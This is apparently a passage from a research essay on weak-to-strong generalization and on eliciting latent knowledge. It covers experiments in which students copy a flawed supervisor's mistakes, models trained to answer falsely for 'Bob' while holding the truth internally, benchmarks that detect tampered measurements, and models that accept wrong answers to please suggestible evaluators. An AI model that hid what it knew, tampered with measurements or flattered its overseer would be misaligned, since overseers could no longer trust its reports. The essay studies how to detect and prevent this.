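Confident errors produce the largest training updates when the reporter trains on labels and the smallest when it trains on rewards. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) studies a method that compares several answers to the same prompt and provides no training signal if all of them succeed or all fail. At the start of training, all the answers failed on 57.5% of the prompts and all succeeded on another 22.5%. An improved method raised the share of problems the model solved on the first try by 11.9 percentage points, but raised the share it solved at least once in 100 tries by only 2.2 points. Training had mostly made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

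A yes/no reporter will usually keep a small chance of giving either answer, but a reporter that writes a free-form account of what happened in the vault has far more to discover. If it never writes that a thief used flaw 9, it can't be rewarded for that account, even though the team could confirm it.

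## What do experiments with imperfect supervisors show?

To study flawed supervision, researchers train a model on labels from a supervisor that makes mistakes, using questions whose answers they already know. They then check whether the model gives the true answers or repeats the mistakes. In most of these experiments, the supervisor is a smaller AI model than the one it trains, so predicting its labels takes little computation. The experiments are therefore good tests of whether a model copies mistakes, but weaker tests of whether it moves toward the truth when predicting correct verdicts takes a lot of computation.

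### Strong students and weak supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used language models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct answers to find its ceiling. Their measure of success, performance gap recovered (PGR), is

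(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 50%. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of zero.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
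| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% when the models are close in size | Falls |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little change |

A perfectly truthful student would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. These students often agreed noticeably more than that, so they had copied some mistakes. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to do so. In the earlier comparison of image classifiers, by contrast, a large network matched more wrong labels than a small one. Those labels came from people, and Burns and colleagues suggest that one pretrained model's errors may be hard for another to fit from limited data.

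Longer training made the copying worse. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language questions and 5 on the chatbot preferences, but finding that peak requires the correct answers. Burns and colleagues expect that, with unlimited data, ordinary training would lead the student to imitate its supervisor perfectly.

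Adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the label, reduced the copying. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term helps because the student's first answer is usually better than the label. Like the forgiving loss described earlier, though, it could also entrench a reporter's shortcuts.

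The small supervisors took little compute to run, so the students had enough compute to imitate them. But each student had to infer its supervisor's quirks from the labels alone, and those quirks may have had no simple description in terms of the student's own features.

### Varying how easy the supervisor is to simulate

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues tested this explanation by controlling how well the student could simulate the supervisor. They trained simple linear classifiers on the internal values of a mid-sized language model as it read science questions. Each supervisor used only the first *k* of these values, while its student used all of them and could therefore reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the rest. Each supervisor learned from 10,000 questions with correct answers and then labelled another 13,000 for its student.

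For comparison, the researchers replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones, then flipped some at random until their accuracy matched the supervisor's. In a third version, they randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 values.

| Errors in the labels | What the student could predict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor's own | All of them | Little improvement on the supervisor |
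| Random flips | None of them | Much higher accuracy than the labels |
| The 300-value supervisor's own, plus random flips | Only the supervisor's own | Accuracy close to that of the 300-value supervisor without the flips |

The third result bears most directly on residual errors. The student could not predict the flipped labels, so imitation left it with errors it could not remove. These errors did not push it toward the truth. It settled near the supervisor's unflipped verdicts, because imitating them fitted the remaining labels well.

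Burns and colleagues also changed the pattern of mistakes on the language questions while keeping the error rate fixed. Students learned mistakes on the longest questions much faster than they learned a weak model's mistakes. When the mistakes were random, the students' accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

In the most extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's verdict to every question. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence term. All the supervisors in these tests were easy to predict once the student had the right features, and in this one the student only had to read the verdict in the question.

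"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" warns that future models may be much better at imitating people than the paper's student models were at imitating their small supervisors. Models learn a great deal about what people think and say from human-written text, but nothing in the students' pretraining explicitly taught them to predict a weak model. The finding that larger students copy fewer of their supervisor's mistakes might therefore reverse when the supervisor is human.

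Later work supports the distinction between random and patterned errors. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), models learned from their own answers to problems of gradually increasing length. At 19 digits, they performed well even when random labels replaced up to 80% of the new data. The models' own labels did more damage than random labels of similar accuracy. The supervisor was an earlier version of the student, so its mistakes were about as easy for the student to reproduce as possible.

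*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can prefer the truth. Small language models were trained on data in which half the completions were false, and the false ones followed between one and ten rules.

| Rules behind the false completions | Correct completion beats a false one | Probability on the correct completion, out of all the candidates |
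|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| 10 | 90.1% | 38.7% |

More rules spread the probability of error over more false answers, making it easier for the truth to be more probable than any one of them, but the total probability on the truth did not rise. This spreading would not help a yes/no reporter, which has only one false answer to give. When the errors were random, however, a larger model of 86 million parameters put 59% of the probability on the truth, compared with the 50% that would result from matching the frequencies in the data.

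### Mistakes that a student cannot fit

A student may correct its supervisor's mistakes because copying them would make it match fewer of the supervisor's other labels. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) consider a student that gives similar questions the same answer. If the supervisor mislabels one question but labels many similar ones correctly, the student can match the wrong label only by getting some of the similar questions wrong.

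Their condition, called expansion, requires the mislabelled questions to be well mixed with correctly labelled ones that have the same true answer. More exactly, whenever a large enough group of correctly labelled questions that the student could get right makes up a share *s* of all the correctly labelled ones, its neighbours must make up more than *c* × *s* of the mislabelled ones. A larger *c* makes the mistakes harder to fit separately.

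For a student that always treats neighbours alike, and under some further limits on its errors, Lang and colleagues prove that

student's error rate ≤ disagreement with the labels + α × (1 − 1.5*c*),

where α is the supervisor's error rate and is below one half. Rearranging this shows that the student is certain to beat its supervisor if it disagrees with fewer than 1.5*c*α of the labels. With *c* = 0.8 and α = 10%, the limit is 12%. The student needs some disagreements in order to correct mistakes, but too many remove the guarantee, since they may include correct labels that it has failed to learn.

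One experiment tested the condition on film reviews. The supervisor called a review positive if it contained "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if it contained "horrible" more often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier that used numerical summaries of each review's meaning, and paraphrases served as neighbours. The figures below are the worst of five training runs.

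| True sentiment | Measured expansion, *c* | Supervisor wrong | Student disagrees with supervisor | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 12% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 29% | 35% |

The student had more residual errors (disagreements with the supervisor) on positive reviews, but was no more accurate than the supervisor there. If the figures in each row came from the same run, about 9.5 of the 12 percentage points of disagreement on negative reviews would be corrections of the supervisor. On positive reviews, 13.5 of the 29 points would be corrections, and the rest would be new mistakes.

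Predicting this supervisor took very little computation, since a classifier that counted words could have matched it perfectly. The student's remaining errors came from its features, which summarized each review's meaning without recording its exact words, rather than from a lack of computation.

In the vault, expansion would help with a mistake that the patient team makes only occasionally. If the team misses one theft but catches several that closely resemble it, a reporter that treats them alike will call the missed one a theft too. Expansion fails for the transistor attack if the team misses every case of it and catches nothing similar.

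### When disagreement measures improvement

Under some conditions, the student's remaining disagreement with its supervisor equals its improvement in accuracy. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* extends a result of this kind from squared error to the log loss used in classification. Its theorems either require the set of possible students to be convex, meaning that any average of two students in the set is also in it, or add an error term to account for a set that isn't convex.

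Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for a simple case. The student can express only some functions, and training selects the one closest to the supervisor's answers in squared error. Then

improvement = supervisor's error that the student cannot express − truth that the student cannot express.

If the student can express the whole truth, the second term is zero. The student then disagrees with the supervisor only where it cannot copy a mistake, so every residual error favours truthfulness. If the student cannot express part of the truth, some of the disagreement reflects its own limits, as with the cipher that neither the simulator nor the AI system can read.

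The supervisor's accuracy therefore does not determine how good the student will be. In one of Li and Cai's examples, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. The difference depends on whether the student can express the supervisors' largest errors.

Without some correct answers, nobody can tell whether training on a supervisor's labels reduces error or increases it. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the supervisors and the students give identical answers but the truth differs. By their formulas, training on the first supervisor's labels lowers the squared error from 11.25 to 8.25 in one situation and raises it from 3.25 to 4.25 in the other. Counting a reporter's disagreements with the overseer therefore would not show whether those disagreements were corrections. The supervisors in this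 theory are fixed functions that require no computation, so the theory describes what a student can represent but not how long a verdict takes to compute.

Experiments with language models also suggest that students gain most from supervisors whose mistakes differ from their own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.85 between the similarity of the two models and the student's improvement. Much of this correlation arises because similar models also tend to have similar accuracy, and controlling for the accuracy gap weakens it to −0.35. Some of the improvement came from information the student learned from the supervisor, which is different from getting the student to report information it already had.

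The same work found that models make increasingly similar mistakes as they become more capable. This complicates the 2023 trend, in which the student grew while the supervisor stayed the same. If developers improve an overseer by adding AI assistants that resemble the reporter, the overseer and reporter may increasingly share mistakes, which training would not correct.

### More labels and longer training

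Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove that the same student model can succeed or fail depending on how many labels it gets from a weak supervisor. Both models are linear classifiers with more features than training examples, and each fits all its training labels using the smallest possible weights. The supervisor learns from so few correct labels that it barely does better than guessing. The student has all the supervisor's features and could imitate it exactly, but the feature that determines the true answer stands out more in the student's version of the data.

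With too few weak labels, the student also ends up guessing. Above a threshold number of labels, its accuracy approaches 100% as the problem grows. For one choice of settings that the theorem allows, the threshold is about *n*^1.3 labels from a supervisor trained on *n* examples. For *n* = 10,000, that is about 160,000 labels, ignoring the theorem's unspecified constants.

This student has no residual errors in training because it matches every label, including the wrong ones. It succeeds on new questions because its bias toward small weights strengthens the one signal common to all the labels and spreads the supervisor's mistakes thinly over many features. A model can therefore become truthful without any pressure from residual errors. But Wu and Sahai expect a student trained by gradient descent to start imitating the supervisor once it has far more labels than features. It can then no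 longer memorise the mistakes, and the supervisor's own rule fits the labels best.

The length of training can have a similar effect. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a simple image network that learns from an even simpler one. When data are plentiful, the student corrects its supervisor's errors early in training, but further training can make the student worse. This matches the rise and fall that Burns and colleagues observed. In both theories the supervisor is a linear model, and predicting it takes very little computation.

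Other theoretical results differ on whether ordinary training is enough. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show how a student can learn the easy features of a task from its supervisor and draw the hard ones from its own pretraining. By contrast, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) assumes that both the original model and the weak labels are biased. Under that assumption, no number of labels makes training converge on the truth, because a mixture of two biased sources generally stays biased. Moniri and Hassani's result depends on the student already having good features for the task, and a truthful reporter must already have them too.

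### Models that know the truth but answer otherwise

A model can copy its supervisor's mistakes and still represent the truth internally. Burns and colleagues found signs of this when they used correct labels to train linear probes on a student model's activations. The probes averaged 72% accuracy before the student trained on its supervisor's flawed labels and 78% afterwards, compared with 82% for a student trained entirely on correct labels. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier for a probe to recover, even though the student's own answers were less accurate than the probe's.

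Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created the conflict deliberately. They trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice, and to make mistakes that followed simple rules when it contained Bob. On addition problems, for example, the models were trained to accept a sum in a Bob prompt only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers trained eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets.

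They then trained linear probes on easy questions with Alice's name and tested them on hard questions with Bob's. The best method recovered 75% of the gap between a probe for Bob's answers and a probe for correct ones. A detector based on unusual patterns across the probes also usually detected when a model was answering as Bob. The probes worked best on the middle layers, because some probes on later layers followed the model's output instead of the truth.

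The best method recovered 81% of the gap on addition, where Bob's rule requires the true sum, and 92% on product reviews, where Bob's answer depended only on whether the review contained words from a list. The truth was recoverable even when Bob's rule didn't use it, so the need to compute the true sum for Bob's rule doesn't fully explain the results. However, the models were also trained to give Alice's correct answers, which rewarded computing the truth. A reporter trained only on the overseer's verdicts would not have this second task.

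Bob was meant to be easy to predict, but the models had trouble learning Bob's mistakes about capital cities and who wrote which books. The experiment trained a combined policy directly, so it shows that such a policy can contain readable knowledge of the truth. It does not test whether ordinary training would produce that policy rather than truthful reporting.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built a version of the vault in code. Short programs protect or steal a digital diamond, and three measurements indicate whether it is still there. Some programs interfere with the measurements, for instance by making the vault always print "Diamond". In about 8% of the training examples, all three measurements were positive although the diamond was gone. The researchers trained a model to predict the measurements, then tried to separate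 the examples where the diamond was really there from those where the measurements were faked, without using the true answers.

They also built three other datasets. Each measurement score below is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Dataset | Score for predicting single measurements | Separating real successes from fakes |
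|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.97 | Four techniques clearly beat simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | 0.92 | The best technique beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
| Properties of edited texts | 0.84 | The best technique beat the baselines but fell well short of training on true answers |
| Correctness of short programs | 0.77 | No technique did much better than the baselines |

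The measurements were easy to predict in the vault dataset and hardest to predict in the program correctness dataset, where the model had to foresee test results without running the tests. That difficulty did not help reveal the truth, because the models also had trouble judging whether the programs were correct. The datasets differed in many other ways, but the program correctness dataset shows how a supervisor can be hard to predict for reasons that make honest answers equally hard to produce.

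On the stories, the best technique looked for signs that tampering had partly failed, such as contradictory measurements. Simply training on trusted cases sometimes ranked faked successes above real ones. A reporter's behaviour on easy questions may therefore be a poor guide to what it has learned about hard ones.

A more recent experiment put the conflict into the reward. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model judge whether a user had solved a one-digit addition problem correctly. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the imaginary evaluator was. If these rewards were evenly spread, accepting wrong answers would also average 1 point, so accepting every answer would earn as much as doing the arithmetic and be trivially easy to learn.

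Models trained this way accepted 47.9% of wrong answers, almost the same as before training. Other models were told in each training prompt how suggestible the evaluator was. When these models were then told that the evaluator was not suggestible at all, a level absent from training, they accepted 21.6% of wrong answers. Their overall accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% for the first group. The results varied widely, and three of the nine runs failed to improve.

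The method deliberately trains a combined policy, then changes the overseer that the model is told to satisfy. For the vault, developers would have to describe an overseer that catches every theft, including attacks they have never thought of. The model might then answer truthfully, or it might predict what a slightly better team would find.

### What a costlier supervisor would change

In most of these experiments, a student begins with better knowledge of the task than its supervisor. The argument from residual errors concerns an overseer that spends far more effort on each question than the reporter can. In the 10,000-question example, the overseer is right 98% of the time, but the approximate predictor gives the true answer to only 93.4% of the questions because it misses so many correct verdicts. If a truthful reporter scores 100%, the predictor's PGR is

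(93.4 − 98) / (100 − 98) = −2.3, or −230%.

Burns and colleagues almost always found positive values. Correct labels were usually easy for their students to predict and wrong ones were harder, so their results provide little evidence about how training affects a reporter that falls behind its overseer.

The results on copied mistakes apply here more directly. A capable reporter should learn a simple rule such as "safe when the picture looks normal" at least as easily as a rule about the longest questions, however much computation the overseer uses. Larger students copied less, but that result is less likely to apply here because those students had never learned to imitate their supervisors.

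The students may also have found the truth unusually easy to learn, because their pretraining text probably discussed many of the test questions, whereas nobody may ever have written about what happens in a complicated vault plan. Burns and colleagues partly addressed this with image models that had learned without any labels. One of them, supervised by an older image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time, reached 64.2% accuracy against a ceiling of 74.9%. It recovered about 42% of the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling without having seen the categories named before, although it was still learning to name ordinary objects.

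The experiments also don't separate the supervisor's effort from its accuracy. A larger supervisor's labels take more effort to produce and are also more often correct. The earlier tests, in which quick models predicted a slow judge, came closer to the case of an overseer whose judgment takes a lot of effort, but they could not distinguish truthfulness from imitation. A direct test would need questions whose answers are known to the researchers and already represented in the student. It would also need a supervisor that could search for longer without changing its error rate. Researchers could then measure whether a longer search made the student more truthful on the questions the supervisor got wrong.
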